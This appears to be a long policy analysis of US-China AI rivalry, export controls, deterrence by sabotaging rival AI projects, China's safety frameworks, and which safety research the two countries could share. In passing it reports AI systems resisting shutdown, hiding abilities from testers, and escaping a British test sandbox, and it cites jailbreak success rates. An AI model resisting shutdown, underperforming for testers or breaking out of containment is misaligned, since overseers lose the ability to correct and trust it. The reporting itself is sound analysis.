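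A law would shorten the US lead by more. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days. Over three models in a row, the required waits would add up to six to nine months, about as long as the whole US lead. Companies would lose less time than that, because they could continue development with people and older models during each wait.

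So Amodei's plan depends on China more than its emphasis on leading suggests. To gain a year or two, the United States must either lengthen its lead or persuade Beijing to slow down as well. He proposes to lengthen the lead by banning chip sales to China and penalizing distillation. He also describes four levels of agreement with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, though he thinks a pause is unlikely. The New Indian Express points out that he gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing data about incidents with Beijing. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from the restrictions he recommends.

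### Racing without talks

Opposing a slowdown is more common than opposing talks. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), Leavy sides with Trump, who had rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown. But Trump agreed to a dialogue with Xi less than two weeks later, so opposing both a slowdown and talks is a harder line than his.

In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China proposed the most ambitious plan for winning, a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Such a plan makes sense only if China is certain to race, and *Against Racing to AGI* disputes that it is. Refusing to talk would also remove one of the few ways to find out what Beijing intends.

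A lead doesn't protect the United States from every danger either. If a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model like Mythos, criminals could use it against American hospitals even if the United States has a better model. McGuire, who wants to put far more pressure on China, accepts that reducing such dangers will eventually take cooperation.

Racing might also start the conflict it is meant to prevent. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort if it thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. Beijing could see "a closing window" in the same lead that Washington sees as breathing room.

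In the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, but it decided not to, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. So a government can hold back even when it badly fears a rival's weapon, but whether it does depends partly on what it expects the rival to do after winning. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that a preventive war is more likely when the leading country can't credibly promise not to dominate the other. Amodei's 2024 "entente" plan, which called for a militarily superior coalition, would have made such a promise very hard to believe.

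### Talking from strength

McGuire would limit talks with China to safety while putting as much pressure on it as possible. He sees three ways to make Beijing take an agreement seriously. Washington could relax the export controls and hope China behaved well, or wait for an AI disaster as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis. The third option, which he prefers, is to tighten the controls until China is 18 to 24 months behind instead of eight. He argues that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to welcome even modest limits on it, and would comply with the agreement because it feared that the United States would detect and punish cheating.

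Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the American delegation in Geneva, later made part of this case on behalf of Anthropic. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor under American control that could let China close the gap.

Tighter controls might lengthen the American lead by a few months. On the Institute for Progress's estimate, the present American advantage in computing power should be worth about 13 months. That advantage is about sixteenfold if you count the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. McGuire says China will make only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms have, a fiftyfold difference. If each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time, a fiftyfold advantage would be worth about 18 months.

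That matches the lower end of McGuire's range, but only if distillation stops too. If distillation kept giving Chinese companies six and a half months, the lead would be about 12 months. Chinese companies would also keep the chips they already have. These rough figures suggest that McGuire's target would take nearly complete success against smuggling, rented chips and distillation all at once.

Lengthening the lead would also take a long time. A lead measured in months can't grow by more than one month per month, even if Chinese progress stops completely. Going from eight months to 18 would therefore take at least ten months, or 20 if Chinese companies kept advancing at half the American pace. Amodei thinks AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet sooner than that. A longer lead might help with later dangers, but it would come too late for the ones that worry him most now.

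McGuire's explanation of why China would comply also has a gap. He says nobody could verify an agreement today, but he expects Beijing to fear detection once American AI is far enough ahead. That assumes better AI will be able to find secret training runs inside Chinese data centres, which nobody has shown.

American officials would also have to keep their side of the bargain. McGuire's strategy ends with the United States accepting some limits on its own AI in return for limits on China's, and the United States would have to do this when it was furthest ahead. If no lead ever seems large enough in Washington, as Zilan Qian's conversations there suggest, negotiations will never start, and Chinese officials who notice this have no reason to expect any benefit from cooperating later.

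The pressure may make them less willing to talk in the meantime. Exame reports that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports export controls but, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, doubts that presenting China as an enemy will lead to a good outcome. Export controls slow Chinese companies by denying them chips, and speeches about defeating China don't add to that effect. Such speeches make losing sound worse and winning sound more valuable. In models of an AI race, that makes both countries less willing to hold back.

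### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was still running Scale AI. The paper came out less than two months after Wang's advertisement about winning the AI war, but it is much less supportive of trying to win outright. It argues that if the United States tried to build superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone, China wouldn't wait to see whether it succeeded.

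"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that the United States and China would each sabotage any rival AI project that threatened their survival, and argues that fear of sabotage will deter both from trying to build one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government would start by spying on the rival's project. It could then use hackers or insiders to corrupt the training data or make the finished model perform badly. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling systems and power supply, and in the worst case fire missiles at the data centre.

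Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the situation. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build. Hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it. If they are right, neither country needs to trust the other or sign a treaty to be deterred.

This strategy also puts the United States at risk, because China can make the same threat. The United States is ahead, so it would probably be the first to have a project worth sabotaging. An American government that believed in this kind of deterrence couldn't also count on leading for 24 months without interference, because a longer and more decisive lead would give China more reason to attack.

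Sabotaging a superintelligence project is harder to time than nuclear retaliation. A country can retaliate after seeing a nuclear attack, but it has to sabotage a superintelligence project before the project is finished. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a chatbot is answering questions about recipes. A government that acts too early will have attacked a rival over an ordinary chatbot, but if it waits too long, the model may already exist in several places, and destroying one building won't remove it.

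Secret sabotage is also an awkward deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training often goes wrong by itself, which gives hackers good cover. A company that blames a failed training run on a bug hasn't learned that a rival is able and willing to stop it. Conversely, if runaway Chinese AI agents broke into an American laboratory, Washington might mistake the break-in for sabotage and respond in kind. An incident channel would be more useful if both governments expected sabotage.

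The paper's advice for keeping this standoff stable would require considerable coordination. Each government should know which actions the other would treat as serious escalation. Both should build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. Inspections would help each country distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Washington and Beijing could do little of this without talking, so deterrence by sabotage is a better argument for talks than against them.

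### Can export controls and safety talks coexist?

If pressure on China ended talks, the United States would have to choose between them. In the autumn of 2026 it did both within a few days:

| American pressure | What followed |
|---|---|
| September 8: three agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation | September 20: first session of the AI dialogue; September 24: the presidents meet, and the two governments then announce the incident channel |
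| November 16: the Commerce Department tightens China's access to advanced chips | November 19: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

Biden tightened controls on chip exports to China in October 2023, a month before Xi agreed to AI talks. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union, including in the years when Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline and limits on missile defence.

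But meetings can take place without producing progress. The Geneva delegates spent much of their time on export controls, and the Shenzhen meeting produced no written agreement on AI. The chip rule may have been part of the reason, but Trump's dislike of regulation would explain the result just as well. The dates show only that China will keep attending. It has other reasons to attend, since the presidents also discuss tariffs and the same officials handle trade and AI.

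China can also retaliate against export controls. In September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Beijing responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics and weapons, and Trump threatened to cancel his meeting with Xi. The two still met in Busan, and each side suspended its measure for a year. McGuire treats the loopholes in the chip controls as an American policy choice, but Beijing can make closing them more damaging to the United States.

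Some ways of protecting the lead cause less diplomatic trouble than others. American companies can make distillation harder without new sanctions or anyone else's agreement. OpenAI now hides more of its models' reasoning, and the rate at which its testers could recover that reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%, according to ChinaTalk. Beijing has little basis for demanding that OpenAI reveal more, whereas a chip rule published three days before a summit is much more likely to become the subject of the talks.

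How far export controls and talks can coexist depends on what the talks are for. A country can want warnings about runaway agents even if it can't buy American chips, so the incident channel can probably survive fairly strict controls. Limits on development would be harder to combine with controls, because China would have to stop trying to catch up while the controls were holding it back. McGuire would also keep the controls off the agenda, so Washington would be asking for the largest concession while refusing to discuss what Beijing most wants in return.

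## What does China want from talks on AI safety?

Chinese officials usually bring up American chip controls when the two countries discuss AI, but they care about other issues too. Shortly before official talks on AI resumed in September 2026, Xiao Qian wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Beijing had yet to state a clear agenda, which left Americans to propose many of the topics. Xiao is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that holds the long-running dialogue with Brookings, and wants the official talks to succeed. Without a published agenda, outsiders have to infer China's aims from speeches, party journals, technical standards and the behaviour of companies. These sources suggest different aims because party leaders, security officials, scientists and companies don't all want the same thing.

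### What the leadership says

Xi Jinping's standard phrase is that AI must stay "always under human control". He used it in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, where he also called AI "a trusted tool for humanity" and asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). The phrase dates back to at least 2021, when China's science ministry included it in a set of ethical norms that came from an advisory body chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua.

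In the same passage Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase Chinese diplomats use to object to American export controls. He presented this objection and his demand for human control as one point about safety, though an American negotiator would probably welcome the demand and treat the objection as a separate complaint. Xi did not treat human control as a reason to go slowly, and compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

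In November, a writer using the name Qing Yuan gave a starker warning in *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, the essay warned that AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website republished that part of the essay 11 days later, so its inclusion is unlikely to have been an oversight.

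But the warning is one sentence in a long essay, and Qing Yuan gives more space to faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing Yuan also blames "individual countries" for export controls and closed clubs, arguing that these have destroyed the trust needed for joint risk assessment. Qing Yuan would therefore begin with less sensitive projects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. These might build trust, but they would not directly address the danger of an AI system escaping control.

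Xiao would begin with AI-enabled hacking and biological misuse by criminals and terrorists. She would also have a joint technical group compare testing methods and ways of reporting incidents. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, sees American models themselves as a threat, whether or not anyone loses control of them. In September he wrote that models such as Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

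### The safety association

China's counterpart to the American and British safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that it is a network of existing institutions. Members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and two bodies linked to the industry ministry. One of these, CAICT, tests AI models. The other mostly promotes industrial development, and may be there to balance the people who worry about safety.

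Some of those people are very worried about AI. Andrew Yao, a founder of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans had found a way to create a far more powerful species. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. Xue Lan is also prominent in the network, as is Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, publicly announced the network but does not appear on its website.

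The association has ties to the state, but their nature is unclear. Fu said it had government support, and Singer and colleagues found its leaders' claims of official backing credible but could not tell which part of the government supported it. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff, researchers or budget of its own. It used a Tsinghua address and telephone number, and its website was only in English. The British institute, by comparison, began with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff.

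The association could represent China at meetings abroad, and its best-connected members could take ideas back to Chinese officials. It did not test models itself, although several members did, and nothing suggested that it could order a company to delay a release. Americans seeking a binding promise would have to go to a ministry. Even technical work with the association is awkward for Americans, because the Beijing Academy is on a US trade blacklist.

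The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. Yao and Xue may still be sincerely worried. They needed official support, which was easier to get for a body that could speak for China abroad than for one that would restrain Chinese companies.

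### The world organisation

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is a much more official project. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos.

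The agreement commits members to making AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Alongside it, Xi promised mostly development aid. Over five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and help 30 countries use an AI system for weather warnings. Neither offer would help anyone detect a dangerous model, but many poorer governments want training and technology more than they want tests for runaway AI.

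Critics see the organisation as a Chinese bloc. In a column in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo (2026), a former official who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics notes that every founding member is also a partner in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building projects abroad. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was more welcoming. He attended the signing and said that "a handful of countries" could not govern AI. These views can both be right, because the organisation gives poorer countries a voice they lack in talks between Washington and Beijing and also lets China speak on behalf of a group of governments.

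### Two meanings of "AI safety"

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the Chinese term translated as "AI safety" can include protecting the state. A Chinese official can use the term for a chatbot that spreads banned political content, a hacked power station, or an AI system that deceives its makers.

TC260, a national standards committee, wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The framework's long list of dangers includes models that refuse to shut down, which would also worry American safety researchers. It also classes foreign export controls that cut off chips and software as risks inherent in AI, alongside faulty algorithms and poisoned training data.

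A commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews (2026) compares this list with the debate in the US Congress. American lawmakers mostly ask how powerful a model is and whether people can stop it. The Chinese committee includes those questions but adds threats to official ideology, the loss of cultural diversity, and the strain AI puts on climate targets. The committee's principles for trustworthy AI also include a country's right not to take sides.

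At the Geneva talks of May 2024, the Americans came to discuss extreme risks and thought the Chinese were changing the subject when they raised export controls. But if losing access to chips is itself an AI safety risk, the Chinese were still on the subject. The committee wrote its list in 2026, two years after the talks, so it isn't proof of what the delegates were thinking, and they may simply have wanted the controls lifted. The Americans also treated the other government's conduct as a danger, since the White House's summary mentioned misuse of AI by China.

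The word "regulation" causes similar confusion in unofficial talks. Geopolitechs reports that when Chinese participants say the United States has hardly any AI regulation, Americans cite California's safety law and the consumer protection rules that already apply to AI. The Chinese participants mean a national system in which companies register their models with a regulator. A glossary helps with this kind of misunderstanding, but it would not persuade Washington to treat its own chip controls as a safety hazard.

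### Four objections heard in Beijing

**Safety as containment.** Some Chinese observers think Washington asks for guardrails when its lead is small and relies on pressure when it is large. CNA reports that in September, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development, a China Daily editorial described their appeals as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The editorial compared the companies' proposed coordination to a club that writes its rules before it announces the guest list.

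The suspicion has some basis. Dario Amodei proposed slowing down at home while tightening the chip controls on China. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) also notes Scott Bessent's promise to put American values into AI practices and "roll those out to the world". But Bessent said that the United States could talk because it was ahead, which contradicts the supposed pattern of offering talks from weakness. If suspicious officials see a trap in any offer, whether made from weakness or strength, no offer could change their minds.

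The second objection is that Americans could use joint testing to spy, so many Chinese experts would refuse to give testers access to a model's weights or code. If testers see only the model's answers, China exposes much less, but neither side can be sure what the other is holding back.

The fear applies to products as well as tests. American rules issued in January 2026 require some advanced chips to pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, and the Fudan analysis reports Chinese concern that someone could tamper with them there. China's national database of software flaws also announced what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the model, according to Xiao. American officials similarly worry that Chinese models could be used for spying.

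China may fear that American promises won't last, since Congress or the next president can undo an agreement that a president signs. Geopolitechs adds that if China opened its laboratories or accepted limits, and American politics then changed, a new administration could use whatever China had disclosed as evidence that it was breaking the rules.

The Biden administration agreed to a second round of AI talks, but the Trump administration never held it. This is a good reason for China to avoid concessions it can't take back, but a weak reason to avoid an incident channel, because China would lose little if the next president stopped using it.

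The fourth objection is that a deal between two AI superpowers, which Chinese analysts call a "G2", would look like the rich countries' clubs that Beijing criticises. China presents itself as a champion of developing countries and of rules made at the United Nations. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying in September that "no single country or enterprise" could solve AI's problems alone.

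This affects what kind of deal China would accept more than whether it would accept one. Nine days after Guo's remarks, the presidents met in Washington and the two governments agreed on a bilateral dialogue and an incident channel, which suggests that Beijing doesn't think a modest arrangement will lose it much support. Rules that the two countries wrote together and expected others to follow would be harder to defend at the new organisation in Shanghai.

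### Does China take catastrophic risk seriously?

In words, increasingly. The safety framework has become more specific in each of its three versions, as CNA's account of the first two and the text of the third show:

| Version | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
| 2.0, September 2025 | The same could follow a sudden leap in intelligence; "preventing loss of control" becomes a principle |
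| 3.0, September 2026 | Reports of models that have already resisted shutdown, hidden their abilities from testers and broken into outside systems |

China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change in the second version a "major leap". Wang thought the aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. In the third version, the committee also calls for research into common rules on catastrophic risks, but in the same paragraph it describes innovation and development as the "first priority".

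Talk of this kind does not seem to be meant only for foreigners, since Qiushi's main readers are party officials and some of the same concerns appear in domestic rules. In May 2026 three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. They required developers to get better at noticing, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and said that users should keep the final decision. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI in Beijing, told CNA that it would be the first of its kind in the world.

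China's existing binding rules on AI are mostly about political content. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public have had to assess the chatbots' safety, but Singer and colleagues found that this mainly meant preventing politically sensitive answers. Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months that year until the regulator had finished the rules. If Beijing became as worried about runaway agents as it was about political content, it could probably make companies wait again.

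The Chinese company Zhipu joined a 2024 international pledge to set limits on acceptable risk. By mid-2025, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed a Chinese version. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry organised it, so companies had an official reason to sign.

Published tests are scarcer. By Concordia's count, half of the ten leading Chinese developers released none in the year to spring 2026. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the barriers of a British test environment, researchers told Reuters. American models have done similar things, so this doesn't show that Chinese developers are unusually careless. But it was British testers who found the problem, and Moonshot did not answer Reuters' questions about it.

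Open weights are the hardest test of how serious China is about AI safety. The standards committee admits that users can strip the safeguards from an open model and a developer can't repair every copy after release. A government that put catastrophic risk ahead of growth would want to hold back the weights of its most dangerous models, but Xi called in July for more open source. Fu Ying has defended this policy on safety grounds, arguing that although open models are easier to misuse, more people can inspect them and find their faults. That argument is serious for software flaws but much weaker for a model that can help someone make a pathogen, because finding the problem doesn't remove the copies people already have.

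China's leaders probably believe AI is dangerous, enough to write the risks into standards and plan for emergencies. But there is little sign yet that they would accept slower growth because of those risks. That is a weak reason for Americans to refuse talks, since Trump has said much the same about the United States.

### Superintelligence, or AI in every factory?

Chinese policy mostly favours wide use of AI. The government's "AI Plus" programme aims to put AI into industry, farming, health care, schools and public services. The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* cites a report that roughly 80% or more of firms in major Chinese industries had already adopted AI. The figure comes without a definition of adoption, so it may include firms that barely use AI. The Fudan analysis argues that Washington's real worry is that China could be the first to use AI on a huge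 scale, even if it never builds the most powerful model.

Private investment in AI is about 23 times larger in the United States than in China, according to the Fudan analysis. That figure excludes state funding, which matters more in China, but a gap that large also suggests that China isn't putting everything into a race for superintelligence.

Most of this evidence is hard to interpret because China is short of chips. A country that can't train the largest models will naturally concentrate on using smaller ones well, whatever it would prefer. The most telling case is therefore one in which China could have had more chips. In May 2026 Reuters reported that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or about 750,000 if every company bought the maximum. By late that month Nvidia had delivered none. Trump said that China had chosen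 not to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips.

The Fudan analysis also blames American conditions, including a payment to the US government and the testing that raised fears of tampering. But officials who expected superintelligence within a year or two, and thought it would decide everything, would probably have accepted those conditions. Chinese officials' caution suggests they are not rushing to build superintelligence that soon. It doesn't rule out a slower race, because a government that wanted to build superintelligence in ten years would have good reason to rely on its own chips.

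Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than the official plans. According to Xiao, Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), have both recently spoken publicly about artificial general intelligence, though they also stress testing and responsible release. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters, and for more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, Xinhua reported. Those data centres could serve ordinary cloud customers, train a frontier model, or do both at different times of day.

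For now, it seems that the state wants AI used throughout the economy, while some leading Chinese companies also want to build general intelligence, and that the state has no reason to stop them as long as their models help industry. These aims could diverge if AI began to speed up its own development. The standards committee acknowledges this possibility in its preface, warning that AI's progress might outrun people's ability to foresee and control it. If that happened, Beijing would have to decide whether to treat a self-improving system as the best tool its factories could have or as the loss of control it says it wants to prevent.

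## What safety work can the two sides share without helping each other compete?

American and Chinese officials may agree that AI is dangerous and still refuse to share safety research, because much of it also makes models more useful. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to make chatbots honest, polite and unwilling to help with crimes. A developer shows people pairs of answers from a model and asks which they prefer. It uses their choices to train a second model to score answers, then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

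This procedure doesn't separate safety from usefulness, because the score reflects whatever people prefer, and they like correct answers as well as harmless ones. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers used the method to make a model both helpful and harmless, and the new model beat the original on almost every test. RAND adds that a Chinese company could use the same method to reward answers that follow Communist Party ideology.

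*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such side effects "capabilities externalities". Truthfulness is another example, since a model that makes fewer false statements is more accurate. Teaching a model to state its confidence accurately should have a smaller side effect. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that, across dozens of models, many safety scores rise with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A rival's better safety score may therefore only show that the rival has built a stronger model. The correlation doesn't prove that safety methods make models more capable.

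Two of RAND's other examples are more convincing. A test of whether a model can hack into computers could also be used to train a model to hack. Research on how models work internally has, in a few cases, inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to developers who are short of chips. Sharing safety work could also indirectly encourage riskier uses of AI. If Chinese AI became somewhat more reliable, China's army might trust it with decisions that the AI still couldn't make safely. American officials once refused to share nuclear weapon locks with Pakistan, partly because they feared that Pakistan would then keep its weapons closer to readiness.

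China's researchers will probably discover most of these methods anyway. RAND accepts this but replies that a delay of a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. That is a reasonable argument for guarding new methods, but it doesn't apply to methods Chinese developers already use, such as RLHF.

### Four risks and four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues replaced the general worry with four separate risks:

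1. Joint work could advance AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities. In 2015, for example, a Microsoft laboratory in China introduced a design for deep neural networks that moved the whole field forward.
2. It could help the rival more than it helps you, and so shrink your lead.
3. It could expose other secrets. Researchers who want to know how badly AI hackers could damage a power grid need to know the grid's weaknesses.
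4. It could give a rival an opening for sabotage, such as a chance to hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both countries use.

They then applied these risks to four kinds of work. Verification research develops ways to check claims about AI, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. Shared protocols are written procedures for tasks such as reporting incidents or deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Infrastructure means shared tools, from testing software to a jointly owned computing centre. Evaluations are tests of AI models.

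| | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Minimal: it checks claims about a system without improving the system | Minimal: the two sides can check only properties they both already know about | Minimal to moderate: building checks into chips may require details of the hardware | Minimal to moderate: a rival could plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
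| Shared protocols | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: both sides can keep to what they both know | Minimal: they can avoid topics that touch national security | Minimal: nobody handles the other side's systems, though countries sometimes bend standards in their own favour |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: the same tools can serve ordinary AI research | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use them to catch up, but its partners might notice | Moderate: connecting new tools to existing systems can reveal how those systems work | Moderate: a partner could misuse shared computers or plant a backdoor |
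| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: techniques that get the best out of a model in a test can have other uses | Minimal to moderate: the rival learns those techniques | Moderate: tests for hacking or weapons contain specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint tests may give a rival access to a model, though it would struggle to abuse that access unnoticed |

Verification research is safer to share because confirming a claim requires less information than discovering a fact. If a developer says it trained a model on a particular dataset, an inspector only has to check whether that is true. Without such a claim, the inspector has to find out what the data were, and may learn much more in the process. Governments can also limit in advance what an inspector sees. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other but limited the cameras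 to an agreed resolution. To guard against sabotage, the two sides could publish the verification software and pay outsiders to find flaws in it.

Shared protocols are safer still, because neither side leaks anything by writing down what both already know. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer must act. Thresholds are its first example of something that competitors could share out of self-interest, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, so the idea has some support among the companies that would have to share.

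Sharing evaluations carries more risk because they involve elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers need elicitation to find dangerous abilities that appear only after clever prompting, but it can also make models more useful. In an early case, testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers then built the instruction into some of their products. A laboratory that shared a similar technique today would help its rival improve its models.

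The ratings are judgements by 22 people, none of whom listed a Chinese institution. A Chinese group might well have rated joint testing as riskier, given Chinese worries about spying. Two of the authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the IDAIS meetings and so has an interest in finding topics for them. More importantly, Bucknall and colleagues rated only the risks and left the benefits for later research. Protocols are safe to share largely because they transfer so little, and a country that already knows everything in a protocol may not become much safer by signing it.

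### What the two countries' own documents have in common

Sharing also requires both sides to want the same information. To find out what information both want, Siddiqui and colleagues studied what each country tells its own people. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that developers publish with new models. They left out international declarations, which governments write for foreigners.

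Researchers who read both languages went through each document line by line and labelled every passage about a risk or a way of governing AI, which gave them 430 quotations. Two of them then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and discussed where their judgments differed. The team didn't calculate how often the labellers agreed, so other researchers might have labelled some passages differently.

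| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users knowing too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
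| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; legal liability; pilot schemes |

The two countries agree most on ordinary product quality. On topics where they agree moderately, they often use the same word for different policies. Joe Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, because such a model might be dangerous. China also has a registration system, but it covers services that could sway public opinion. American documents recommend outside auditors as a check on companies, whereas Chinese ones mostly describe them as a convenience for companies that can't test their own systems.

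The two countries have also approached dangerous capabilities differently. In American documents, the question was how much AI adds to what a would-be weapon maker could already find on the internet. In China, CAICT grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as content a chatbot shouldn't produce. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a safety standard and removed them from a later one.

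The study's American evidence is partly out of date. Of its 189 American quotations, 161 came from executive-branch documents, and many of those came from Biden's order, which is no longer in force. Chinese practice has also changed. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models for seven kinds of extreme risk and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them. But according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Chinese developers knew about tests for dangerous capabilities and hadn't adopted them systematically. The overlap on this topic is probably larger now than in 2024, at least among Chinese scientists.

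According to one of the two studies, protocols are the least risky thing to share, and many of them concern how to assess a risk and what to disclose about it. In the other study, these were among the topics on which the two countries' documents agreed least. American and Chinese officials could therefore discuss risk assessment without giving much away, but they would first have to explain what they mean by it.

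### Three designs for the talks

Three proposals from 2026 describe how the US and Chinese governments could exchange safety work. All three would keep the talks separate from bargaining over chips, but they differ on who should take part and what the talks should achieve.

MacCarthy and Schonander want regular meetings between technical experts from government agencies, accompanied by officials senior enough to give the talks weight. The experts would describe how they test for a short list of dangers: hacking, help with weapons, and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would promise anything in return for what it heard. MacCarthy and Schonander think it would be too ambitious for the governments to use the talks to negotiate limits, as Chris McGuire wants, or to define red lines, as Paul Triolo suggests.

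The talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to the best American models, and any pressure on China to stop publishing its models' weights. The experts could still discuss how to make open-weight models safer, which nobody yet knows how to do well. Leaving out pressure over open weights is realistic, since Washington also encourages open models, but it leaves the easiest route to misuse open. More generally, talks without bargaining can only help a country do what it already wants. If Chinese officials think a test is worthwhile but costly, an American can explain how to run it more cheaply, but can't offer them anything to offset the cost.

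Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, propose that the two countries first agree on a few severe dangers that plainly threaten both, then compare ways of testing for them and guarding against them. Each side would explain how it looks for dangers without disclosing what it finds. Researchers close to government but outside it could take part, and Britain could help when US-China relations are bad.

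China has more to gain from this at first. Knight and Singer cite American government research in which standard tricks for getting round safeguards worked 94% of the time on a DeepSeek model from 2025 and 8% on comparable American ones. They also cite a precedent for China adopting foreign norms. After the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of this kind and set up a national ethics committee. But that followed a scandal that embarrassed Beijing internationally, and a quiet technical meeting wouldn't create the same pressure.

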